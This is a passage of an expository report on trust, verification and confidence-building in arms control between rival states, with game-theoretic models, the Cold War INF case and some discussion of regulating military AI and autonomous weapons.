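# Trust between states, multilateral institutions and arms control for military AI

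## Arms control and the problem of trust

Arms control is any restraint, agreed or tacit, that states accept on making, holding, deploying or using weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading, while the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to produce or stockpile the weapons themselves. New START, whose term ran to February 2026, capped the number of US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Other treaties govern only how armies may use a weapon in war. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also count unwritten restraint, such as that shown by Washington and Moscow in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Successful arms control is uncommon. States usually compete in military technology with no formal or informal mechanism to restrain them, according to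 *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from CNAS, a Washington research institute.

The idea of arms control took its present shape in the United States around 1960. Until then, as the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, people mostly regarded disarmament and military policy as separate matters, if not as opposites. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued instead in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies have common interests, above all in military affairs, where common sense expects the sharpest conflict. They list three such interests in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009): avoiding a war that neither side wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes.

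Avoiding an unwanted war depends largely on how much either side would gain by striking first. If the advantage is large and both sides think war is likely, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack before it is attacked. Making each side's forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack weakens that reason. States also use arms control to save money, and a main motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to escape an expensive race in warships. Limits on poison gas have a third aim, which is to make war less destructive.

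None of these aims requires fewer weapons. *Strategy and Arms Control* offered one of several competing definitions of arms control at the time. Arms Control Wonk's collection of definitions includes one by Henry Kissinger, who wanted both sides to develop retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article of the same period, also questions whether arms control must reduce the level of armament. Governments also negotiate for less cooperative reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage over a rival alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that all of them influenced the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Other states can therefore learn rather little about a government's aims from its signature on a treaty.

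### What people mean by trust

Each party to an agreement gives something up because of what it expects from the other. This expectation is usually called trust. Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma (2018), in *Trust in International Relations*, call trust a slippery concept because scholars apply it to leaders, state administrations and the whole structure of multilateral rules. For arms control, it helps to distinguish between a belief about the other party's motives, an expectation about its conduct, and confidence in a system of checks.

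Trust in the strict sense concerns motives. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, defines it as a state's belief, held with some probability, that another state would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. Mistrust is the belief that the other would rather exploit it. Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that relying on a partner who keeps faith only while doing so serves its interests is not trust, since real trust means counting on others to do what is right. That may well be true between friends, but Kydd's definition is probably more useful for rival armed forces, because a government can raise or lower a probability as evidence comes in.

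Predictability is the ability to foresee what another state will do, whatever one thinks of its motives. Confidence in a system of checks is different again: it is reliance on satellites, inspectors or reporting rules to bring a breach to light in time. (A broader notion appears in Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, who write of a feeling of confidence in the international order as such and think that research on trust between leaders takes it for granted.)

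Suppose two rival states agree to limit their missile launchers. After years of studying the other side, analysts in one state are sure that it will respect the limit while satellites can count its launchers, and will break it within a month if the satellites fail. These analysts predict their rival's behaviour very well and have confidence in the satellites. The agreement could last for decades even though they do not trust the rival at all.

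Writing on military AI tends to conflate these meanings. *Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025), a policy brief, defines trust between states as the expectation that others will use AI responsibly and predictably and will keep their commitments, which combines motive with conduct. The brief uses "system trust" to mean confidence that the AI tool itself is reliable and lawful. An army may have excellent reasons to rely on its own software, and neighbouring states may fear that army more as a result.

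### The security dilemma

Imagine two neighbouring states, North and South, neither of which wants any of the other's land. North buys 500 armed drones to stop an invading column at the border, but the drones can also reach South's airfields. South can count the drones but cannot tell what they are for, so it buys 700 of its own. North takes this as proof that it was right to worry and orders more. After a few rounds, both have spent heavily, and each is vulnerable to a surprise attack that the other could not have launched at the start.

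In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Before the First World War, British ministers correctly saw Germany's new ships as a weapon aimed at Britain, but they often overlooked that the British navy had long posed a threat to German trade and colonies.

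Jervis analyses the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, but any one of them can spoil the hunt by running after a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. When the games are applied to the drones, North ranks the outcomes as follows, with 1 as the best. South's ranking is the mirror image.

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
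|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| North arms, South holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| North holds back, South arms | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but North will hold back only if it thinks South will too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, North does better by arming whatever South does, though cooperation becomes possible if the two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly. In both games, North's worst outcome is to be disarmed while South is armed, and Jervis regards the fear of that outcome as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. The outcome is worse for some states than for others, and those that can survive being cheated find it easier to trust. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria,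 surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait, and interfered in its neighbours' affairs to protect itself.

The bottom row also shows why the fear of hidden cheating does more harm than open disagreement. If South openly refuses to limit its drones, North can arm to match. This puts them in the third row, which is expensive, but neither is caught unprepared and they can talk again next year. If South signs and then cheats in secret, North is in the fourth row without knowing it. A well-concealed breach looks like compliance from outside, so even a long period of good behaviour by South does not fully reassure North. North may then keep a hidden reserve as insurance, and if South discovers it, South has proof of bad faith. An agreement that both governments prefer can fail in this way even though neither set out to cheat. Software makes the problem worse because two drones that look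 identical may run quite different programs, and a technician can change a program after the inspector has left.

The security dilemma does not explain every arms race. Some states want their neighbours' land, and restraint by the others then invites attack. Jervis contrasts 1914, when on one reading threats and counter-threats led to war, with 1939, when British conciliation did. A government that sees a rival buying drones has to judge whether the rival is arming out of fear or for conquest, and it can seldom tell from the drones alone.

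### Checking and reassurance

Governments have two main ways of narrowing this uncertainty, one of which is to check what other states are doing. Monitoring means gathering information on another state's actions, with or without its cooperation. Verification includes monitoring, but also requires judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty provide for inspections, while the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services for the SALT agreements of the 1970s. The bans on mines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections and only require members to be open about eliminating their stocks. Inspections can also expose a state's weaknesses, since an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see where the state is vulnerable.

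The other way is to reassure, through confidence-building measures such as notifications, hotlines and data exchanges, which reduce uncertainty without limiting weapons. During the Cold War, Marijan notes, the two sides gave notice of military exercises and admitted observers, so that neither would mistake routine activity for cover for an attack. If North told South a week ahead that it would fly 300 drones along the border, North would keep all 300, but South would be less likely to put its missiles on alert.

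### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. Most of it does work other than firing weapons, such as scheduling repairs, sorting satellite images, translating intercepted messages or suggesting targets to an officer. The term is much broader than "autonomous weapon system", which means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that picks out a vehicle and destroys it on its own is an autonomous weapon system. A program that draws up a list of targets for a human to approve is military AI but not an autonomous weapon system.

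In practice, the line between fully autonomous weapons and other weapons is less clear, and press descriptions differ on where it falls. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes weapons that select and attack targets without human control, whereas Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* describes weapons that do so "with limited or no human intervention". The second description could include the system in journalists' accounts from Gaza, cited by Marijan, in which operators spent about 20 seconds on each target that a program had proposed. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical those accounts are. If they are accurate, a human approved each strike, and a treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would not cover the system.

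The wide class is also harder to regulate. Lamberth and Scharre describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that comes mostly from civilian firms and has many civilian uses. A rule against "AI" is harder to understand than a rule against poison gas, because experts disagree about what the term includes. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states could at most prohibit particular uses, and only those they can define clearly and check.

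### The main institutions

Discussions of the subject usually refer to four international bodies. The United Nations General Assembly gives every member state one vote and passes non-binding resolutions that show how much support a rule has. Pearson points out in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the Assembly has taken up military AI as a whole, as well as autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans lasers designed to blind permanently. Its members agreed in November 2026 to continue their discussions of autonomous weapons in Geneva for two more years. They decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. The other two bodies carry out inspections of a kind that does not exist for military AI. The International Atomic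 Energy Agency in Vienna inspects nuclear sites and accounts for the material in them, to detect whether a state is diverting any of it to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague sends inspectors to chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles.

### Five views and three questions

Scholars and diplomats disagree about how much arms control can achieve between states that mistrust each other. Some hold that rivals can earn each other's trust by taking steps that would be too damaging for a state with hostile aims to fake. Others think that verification can replace trust, provided that it exposes a breach early enough for the injured side to respond. A third group argues that standing rules, meetings and agencies make states more predictable to one another, even where suspicion remains. Those who see rivalry as the main influence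 on states reply that the great powers accept only limits that serve their competitive interests, whatever institutions do. Some governments and campaigners want willing states to adopt rules now, without waiting for the reluctant powers, because they expect the rules to influence those powers eventually.

These views differ on three questions about military AI. The first is whether it resembles missiles, which a satellite can count, or earlier weapons that leave far less for an inspector to see. The second is whether confidence-building measures would work for it, given that so much of what alarms a rival is software. The third is what talks between governments have produced so far.

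## The view that rivals can earn each other's trust

Declarations do little to earn a rival's trust, because a government planning an attack would make the same ones. Scholars who think that rivals can earn each other's trust look to costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would not fake because it would lose too much. For example, South could move its drones so far from the border that they could no longer reach North. It would give up little by doing so if it only wanted to defend itself, but a great deal if it had been preparing an invasion.

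The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned this idea into a formal theory of reassurance. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His later book goes further, claiming that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*). If so, offensive realists are wrong to think that states must always assume the worst of each other.

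### A single decision

In the theory, a state is benign if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and hostile otherwise. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Its trust, t, is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. Both states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, for example by keeping to a limit on drones, or to defect by building more. The table condenses the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate the theory.

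| Outcome | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A benign state thus has the preferences of a player in the Stag Hunt, and a hostile state has those of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They suffer equally when a partner takes advantage of them, but only the hostile state gains by taking advantage of a partner that cooperates.

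In a single round, a hostile state always defects, because defecting brings it 2 rather than 1 if the other state cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. If a benign state expects other benign states to cooperate and hostile ones to defect, cooperating brings it 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, an average of 3t − 1. Defecting brings it 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, an average of t. It therefore cooperates only if 3t − 1 is at least t, which means t must be at least 1/2.

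At t = 0.4, for instance, a benign state expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so it defects. If its rival is also benign and has the same doubts, each gets 0, but would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

### A smaller first step

The remedy in Kydd's theory is to begin with something less risky. The two states now play two rounds, and each sees the other's first move before making its second. First-round payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, so α = 0.5 makes the first decision half as important as the second, and α = 2 twice as important. Reassurance succeeds if benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states defect, because each side then knows what kind of state it is facing. Two benign states then cooperate in the second round, while both states in any other pair defect.

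This works only if α lies within certain limits. The derivation below is this report's own calculation from the payoffs in the table, not a result quoted from Yoder and Haynes. It covers the case where t is below 1/2.

A benign state that cooperates expects α(3t − 1) from the first round. With probability t its partner is benign as well, and each then earns 2 in the second round, which adds 2t. If it defects in the first round, it expects αt and nothing afterwards, because the other state now takes it for hostile. It therefore cooperates if

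α(3t − 1) + 2t ≥ αt, which gives α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

A hostile state that defects at once expects 2αt, and again nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be benign, it expects α(2t − 1) from the first round, since it gains α from a benign partner and loses α to a hostile one. In the second round it can exploit any benign partner that it has fooled, which adds 2t. It gives up the pretence if

2αt ≥ α(2t − 1) + 2t, which gives α ≥ 2t.

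The workable range therefore runs from 2t to 2t/(1 − 2t). At t = 0.3, the first decision must be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as important as the second. The next table shows why by listing the total payoff that each kind of state expects at t = 0.3 if its partner takes first-round cooperation as proof of good intentions.

| First-round stakes (α) | Benign state cooperates first | Benign state defects first | Hostile state cooperates first | Hostile state defects first |
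|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

When α is 0.4, the first step carries so little risk that a hostile state does better by faking it. When α is 2, even a benign state finds the step too dangerous. The two kinds of state behave differently only in the middle row.

As long as t is above zero, 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t, so a suitable first step always exists. But the range of suitable sizes narrows quickly as trust falls. At t = 0.1 it runs from 0.20 to 0.25, and at t = 0.01 from 0.0200 to 0.0204. A government facing that much suspicion would need a gesture about a fiftieth as important as the main agreement, and would have to get its size right to within about 2 per cent. It would also need to know how far its rival trusted it. No government can value the withdrawal of a squadron so precisely.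 Offensive realists call this a Goldilocks problem, and doubt that states ever find a gesture that is neither too small to be believed nor too dangerous to make.

The theory also assumes that each state can see what the other did in the first round, which is seldom possible when the concession is a change of software. Mutual defection in both rounds is also always a stable outcome, because a state that expects defection has no reason to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes, like Kydd, set this outcome aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to gain from cooperation, but it seems more realistic for governments that have been hostile for decades.

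### The theory in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each of 18 sessions, participants played the two-round game between 24 and 43 times and were paired at random each time. Players were told whether they were benign or hostile, but were told only the probability that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round.

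In the second round, a benign player earned $1 from mutual cooperation, $0.67 by exploiting a partner, $0.33 from mutual defection and nothing if the partner exploited them. For hostile players, the first two amounts were reversed. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and stated how confident they were.

These amounts are in the same proportions as the payoffs above, so the same limits apply. At t = 1/3, the workable range runs from 0.67 to 2, which matches Yoder and Haynes's theoretical predictions. Hostile players should sometimes fake cooperation at 0.6, the two types should separate completely at 0.8 and 1, and everyone should defect at 2, where a benign player is exactly indifferent.

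The experimenters deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. In theory, benign players should have cooperated in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and pairs of benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of them.

The signals worked in the predicted direction. As first-round stakes rose from the lowest level, hostile players stopped cooperating sooner than benign ones did. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also raised their trust more after a cooperative move when the stakes were higher. Benign pairs reached cooperation in the second round most often at intermediate stakes, as predicted.

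But they reached it much less often than the theory implies. Across all levels of trust, the highest rate was just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. Even when each player had a 2/3 chance of being benign, the rate peaked at 54 per cent, compared with a predicted 100 per cent. When the chance was 1/3, benign pairs failed to cooperate in 60 to 80 per cent of cases at intermediate stakes. Low initial trust was therefore an obstacle that careful choice of the first step did not remove.

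Many players were more suspicious than the odds justified. Where a benign player should have cooperated in the first round, 43.4 per cent of choices were defections. With high trust and α = 0.6, defecting first earned an average of $0.65, compared with $0.91 for cooperating. Players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for cooperators. Dislike of risk may explain some of the defections, but it does not explain why the defectors guessed worse. Practice did not help, since behaviour hardly changed during a session.

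Students playing for a dollar may not behave as a cabinet would. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials may reason more carefully and come closer to the predictions. Governments can also talk to each other, and they deal with the same rival for decades. But no government knows the odds or the payoffs as exactly as the players did. The percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to diplomacy. The harm done by low trust is more likely to carry over because it has an algebraic explanation: when the workable range is narrow, a gesture of roughly the right size will often miss it.

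### Domestic policy as a signal

Reassurance thus seems hardest for the bitter rivals who need it most. Roseanne McManus and her co-authors propose a way round this in "The Domestic Sources of International Trust", a 2026 article in the *American Political Science Review*. According to Penn State's summary, *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, a state's domestic policies can reveal its intentions abroad without letting a rival exploit it.

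The article starts from a two-round game much like Kydd's, with no domestic policy, and finds that states cannot build trust if they begin with too little of it. This appears to contradict Kydd. One likely reason is that both rounds in this game are equally important, so α is always 1. In the tables above, α = 1 lies within the workable range only if t is at least 0.25. A benign state with less trust than that needs a smaller first step, which this game does not allow.

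Fixed stakes are only part of the explanation. McManus and her co-authors illustrate their model with numbers in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 to either kind of state and mutual defection 0. A state whose partner exploits it loses 0.9. A hostile state gains 1.5 from exploiting a partner, while a benign state loses 0.1 by doing so. Applying the earlier method to these numbers (again a new calculation, not theirs) puts the minimum level of trust at 0.30 when the two rounds are equally important. If the states can choose the stakes of the first round, the minimum falls only to about 0.17. For example, at t = 0.1, a hostile state stops faking cooperation only if α is above 0.174, but a benign state cooperates only if α is below 0.143, so no value of α meets both conditions.

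The rest of the difference comes from the reward for deception. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a hostile state gains 2 by exploiting a partner in the second round, the same amount a benign state gains there from mutual cooperation. In the other set of payoffs, the hostile state gains 50% more than the benign one, so it will accept a larger loss in the first round to win undeserved trust. The claim that benign states can always find a convincing signal therefore depends on how much a hostile state could gain by cheating later, and that gain might be very large if a hidden advantage in weapons could decide a war.

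Domestic policy helps because its results depend less on what the rival does. If North cuts its missiles and South does not, North is in danger, but if North frees its political prisoners, most of the consequences are the same whatever South does next. McManus and her co-authors call this property independence and measure it from 0, where the result depends fully on the rival's choice, to 1, where the rival's choice has no effect.

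With these numbers, independence above 0.45 is enough for a benign state to choose the cooperative policy even if it is certain that its rival will exploit it. At exactly 0.45, it expects −0.045 from either policy (0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.9 for the cooperative one and 0.45 × (−0.1) for the alternative). When both states' first choices pass this threshold, they can build trust however little they start with. The Goldilocks problem also goes away, because no domestic step is too big for a benign state to risk. A hostile state finds such a step unattractive because it would have to govern at home against its own preferences.

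A government's domestic policies can reveal its foreign aims only if the two are connected, and the connection is loose. A new speed limit, for example, reveals nothing about foreign policy. McManus and her co-authors accept that the same reform may reassure one foreign government and alarm another. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, officials in Washington suspected the new leader, Park Chung-hee, who had once had Communist ties, and at first held back their support. Park suppressed Communists at home and began an authoritarian programme of modernisation. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the new regime offered much hope, and President Kennedy received Park later that year. Repression had reassured the United States because American officials wanted to know whether Park was anti-Communist.

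A government also cannot produce such a signal whenever it likes. The signal is safe to send because the policy is worth having for its own sake, and a government that sees no merit in free speech is unlikely to permit it just to calm a rival. McManus and her co-authors suggest that domestic reform might one day help the United States and China begin building trust, but that would probably have to wait until one of them wanted the reform for other reasons.

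### Gorbachev's reassurance of the West

The main test of these theories is the end of the Cold War. In the early 1980s Ronald Reagan thought that the Soviet Union had broken its arms agreements and was seeking world domination, and Soviet leaders thought the United States was unreliable. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985 wanting to end a competition that his country could hardly afford. Within three years the two governments had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear missiles, and in 1988 Reagan said in Red Square that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an evil empire.

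Kydd treats the INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, as the first important costly signal that Soviet aims had changed. McManus and her co-authors think the process began earlier, with domestic policy. In 1986 the Soviet government released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, which impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics in Washington. Glasnost, the policy of openness, allowed much freer speech. Under perestroika, the restructuring of the economy, laws legalised private enterprise in 1986 and, in 1987, let state firms set their output according to demand. Gorbachev expected these policies to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and the West could do little to exploit them.

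There is good evidence that Western leaders noticed Gorbachev's reforms. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union and later ambassador in Moscow, believed that Soviet efforts at human rights reform did more than anything else to persuade Secretary of State George Shultz that the two sides had compatible goals. Journalists who watched Margaret Thatcher meet Gorbachev in late 1987 reported that she gave his reforms almost as much weight as the arms talks, and saw the reforms as a sign that the talks would progress. Western governments encouraged the reforms, which helped persuade Gorbachev that they were not simply waiting for him to fail.

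It is harder to tell how much the reforms contributed to the treaty. Gorbachev also made large concessions in the negotiations, including dropping his demand that any deal on these missiles limit American missile defence. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before Gorbachev came to power, and political setbacks in 1986 and 1987 gave his administration its own reasons to seek an agreement. Some of the most striking reforms also came too late to explain the treaty. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988, and the party conference that convinced a senior CIA analyst that the Soviet system had really changed met in the summer of 1988, about half a year after the signing.

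A more basic doubt is whether a hostile Soviet leader would have avoided these reforms. A government that meant to keep competing with the West also had reason to want a more productive economy, and could have legalised private business to pay for weapons. Freeing dissidents and tolerating criticism of Stalin are harder to explain that way, because they weakened the party's control of the country. They were probably better evidence of Soviet intentions, even though they had less to do with military power.

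### Trust between leaders

Trust is something people feel, but the theories above treat each state as a single player. In *Trusting enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler proposes that scholars study the relationship between leaders as a subject separate from the individual and the state. In a review also titled *Trusting enemies*, Hosking (2019) notes that Wheeler considers face-to-face bonding between leaders essential to building trust between hostile states. Hosking agrees with much of this but questions parts of Wheeler's account of the historical cases.

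In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) apply the argument to the INF Treaty. They describe Gorbachev as understanding the security dilemma. He saw that Soviet forces arranged for an offensive in Europe gave the West good reason to be afraid, and before the Reykjavik summit of 1986 he warned colleagues that the Americans would never accept proposals that weakened their security. But making concessions to ease a rival's fear is still risky, because the rival may exploit them. In this account, Gorbachev took the risk because he had come to trust Reagan.

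The change began at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. Until then Reagan had seen Gorbachev as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals", and Soviet officials expected little from Reagan. At Geneva each leader pledged that his country would not seek military superiority. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Soviet official who later advised Gorbachev, wrote in his diary that the arms race was continuing and nothing had changed militarily, but that relations had reached a turning point. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that Gorbachev's new view of Reagan was necessary but not sufficient for the treaty.

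Wheeler and colleagues test for trust by asking whether a leader accepts being vulnerable to the other side. Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka object that people who really trust someone hardly feel vulnerable to them. Wheeler and colleagues reply that this may describe old allies such as Britain and the United States, but that leaders who are only beginning to trust each other know what they are risking. Another weakness of the test is that a leader may accept a risk because the alternatives are worse. Gorbachev badly wanted to spend less on defence, and might have signed a similar treaty with a president he distrusted. The diaries and summit records show that his opinion of Reagan improved, but not what he would have done if it had not.

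Leaders' meetings also do not reliably produce trust. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, a set of reviews of Wheeler's book, observes that only one of his three cases ended in a bond of trust and an agreement. Kydd's theory suggests that friendliness at a summit is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a hostile leader gives up almost nothing by being friendly.

A leader who rightly trusts a counterpart must still consider how long that counterpart will stay in power. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish confidence that a leader means well from confidence that he can keep his promises, since domestic politics may prevent him from doing so. During the Cold War, American officials similarly argued that Soviet leaders who intended to keep an agreement might later change their minds. A change of leader is the extreme case, because the successor did not take part in the meetings that built the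 trust.

Relations improved more slowly after George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, while the new administration settled in. By the autumn Bush had publicly said he hoped perestroika would succeed and had offered more than a dozen proposals for cooperation. He had not been Gorbachev's partner at Geneva, but he could see the reforms for himself. He also inherited the INF Treaty, whose inspections let American officials check what the Soviet Union did with its missiles whether or not Bush trusted Gorbachev.

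## The view that verification can stand in for trust

Those who think that verification can stand in for trust want arms agreements to rest on checks like those in the INF Treaty rather than on opinions of the other side's leaders. Suppose North and South each agree to keep no more than 500 drones, and North can count South's drones every morning. If South builds a 501st, North sees it the next day and starts building too, so South gains a day's lead but loses the agreement. South would therefore keep to the limit whether it wanted conquest or only to be left alone, and North does not need to know which.

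On this view, verification would remove the fear of hidden cheating from the security dilemma. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that with enough monitoring there is "no need for trust", whatever either state's ambitions. They also point out that secrecy about weapons is a choice. A government cannot easily prove how determined it is to fight, but it can prove that it is not building missiles by letting the other side inspect.

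Arms control is rarer than we would expect if verification were all it required. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states, while in 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this scarcity to a transparency-security trade-off, because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

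### A deal watched from outside

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between a monitoring state and an arming state, called North and South here. In each period North attacks South, builds up its own forces, or offers a division of what is in dispute. If South accepts the offer, it secretly decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, North finds out at once, because South wants North to know about its new strength. If it fails, North detects the attempt with probability τ. An armed South could demand a larger share, so without an agreement South tries to arm, and North either tolerates this or fights.

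In a deal, South gives up arming and North offers it better terms in return. If North catches South cheating, both go back to the situation without a deal. The deal is "closed" if North relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. It is "open" if South also helps, for instance by admitting inspectors or handing over data. A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

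Here δ is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. S is the surplus, or what the two states save by avoiding conflict and arming. G is South's gain from arming, compared with what it would get if North caught and punished it.

The right-hand side is South's expected gain from one attempt to arm, minus the cost of the attempt. The square brackets on the left contain the probability that North finds out, either because the attempt succeeds or because it fails and North detects it. If North finds out, South loses its reward for complying, which can be at most S because North would prefer no deal to giving more.

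An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. With δ = 0.9, a prize worth 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. Suppose that a conflict would leave North with 8 and South with 1, destroying the remaining 1, and that an armed South could count on 5. Then S = 1 and G = 4. If an attempt to arm costs 0.05 and succeeds one time in ten, the attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.31 to South. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. The loss is at least as large as the gain when τ, the chance of detection per period, is at least 0.22/0.81, or about 0.27.

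Detection at that rate is far from certain. If South cheated in every period, it would finish arming before North caught it about 29 per cent of the time, but on average it would do no better than by complying. However, the required chance of detection rises steeply when the other numbers change.

| Change to the example | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.27 |
| Conflict destroys 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.65 |
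| An attempt to arm succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.68 |
| South gains 8 from arming instead of 4 | 0.72 |

North therefore has to watch most closely the weapons that South could build quickly or that would shift the balance most. This implies that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of 100 warheads than under a total ban, since a few hidden warheads matter less when it openly has 100. The chance of detection also depends on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and look nothing like merchant vessels, with cyber weapons, which are hard to see. Much military AI is as hard to see as cyber weapons.

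### A deal with inspectors

If North's own intelligence is not good enough, South can fill the gap by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors would learn only whether South was arming, a deal is always possible, however tempting it would be to cheat. South loses nothing by being inspected, and both states avoid the losses of conflict.

This result assumes that each period is short, so that South can achieve little before North reacts. Verification is useful only if there is time to act on its warning. In the example above, if an attempt to arm had more than about a 0.26 probability of success, even certain detection would not deter South.

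Real inspectors also learn how thick the walls of a base are, how many of its aircraft can fly and who guards the gate, all of which would help North in a war. An open deal must therefore allow enough monitoring to deter South from cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that North would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement (the security requirement).

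The second limit is that inspections can improve North's prospects in a conflict so much that no division of the 10 satisfies both states. South can always expel the inspectors and then start arming, which is worth about 1.34 to it (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, less the cost of the attempt). South won't accept less than that, so North can get at most 8.66. North could expect 8 from a conflict before any inspections, and a settlement becomes impossible if inspections raise this above 8.66.

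How soon North reaches that point depends on what the inspectors see along the way. Suppose that satellites and spies alone detect cheating with a probability of 0.1, too little for a closed deal. If South makes its missiles at an isolated factory, North's prospects might reach 8.66 only when inspections have raised the detection chance to 0.6. Any inspection scheme between 0.27 and 0.6 then supports a deal. If South assembles them inside its main air bases, the ceiling might be 0.2. North needs at least 0.27 and South can safely allow no more than 0.2, so they make no deal, although a conflict will cost them 1 between them. (The minimum also shifts a little in an open deal, because inspections change what each side could expect from a conflict, but 0.27 is close enough here.)

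The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, that a state can make quickly at many sites, or that resemble civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when a secretive government keeps the weapon near its other secrets. This may explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, to much criticism, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives needed for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman suggest that access to those bases would also have given the United States a list of targets, so Iran might have refused a stricter deal.

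### Iraq's inspections, 1990–2003

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A verified ban would have been far better for both Iraq and the United States than the sanctions, air strikes and invasion that happened instead. But American intelligence could not verify a ban from outside the country. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

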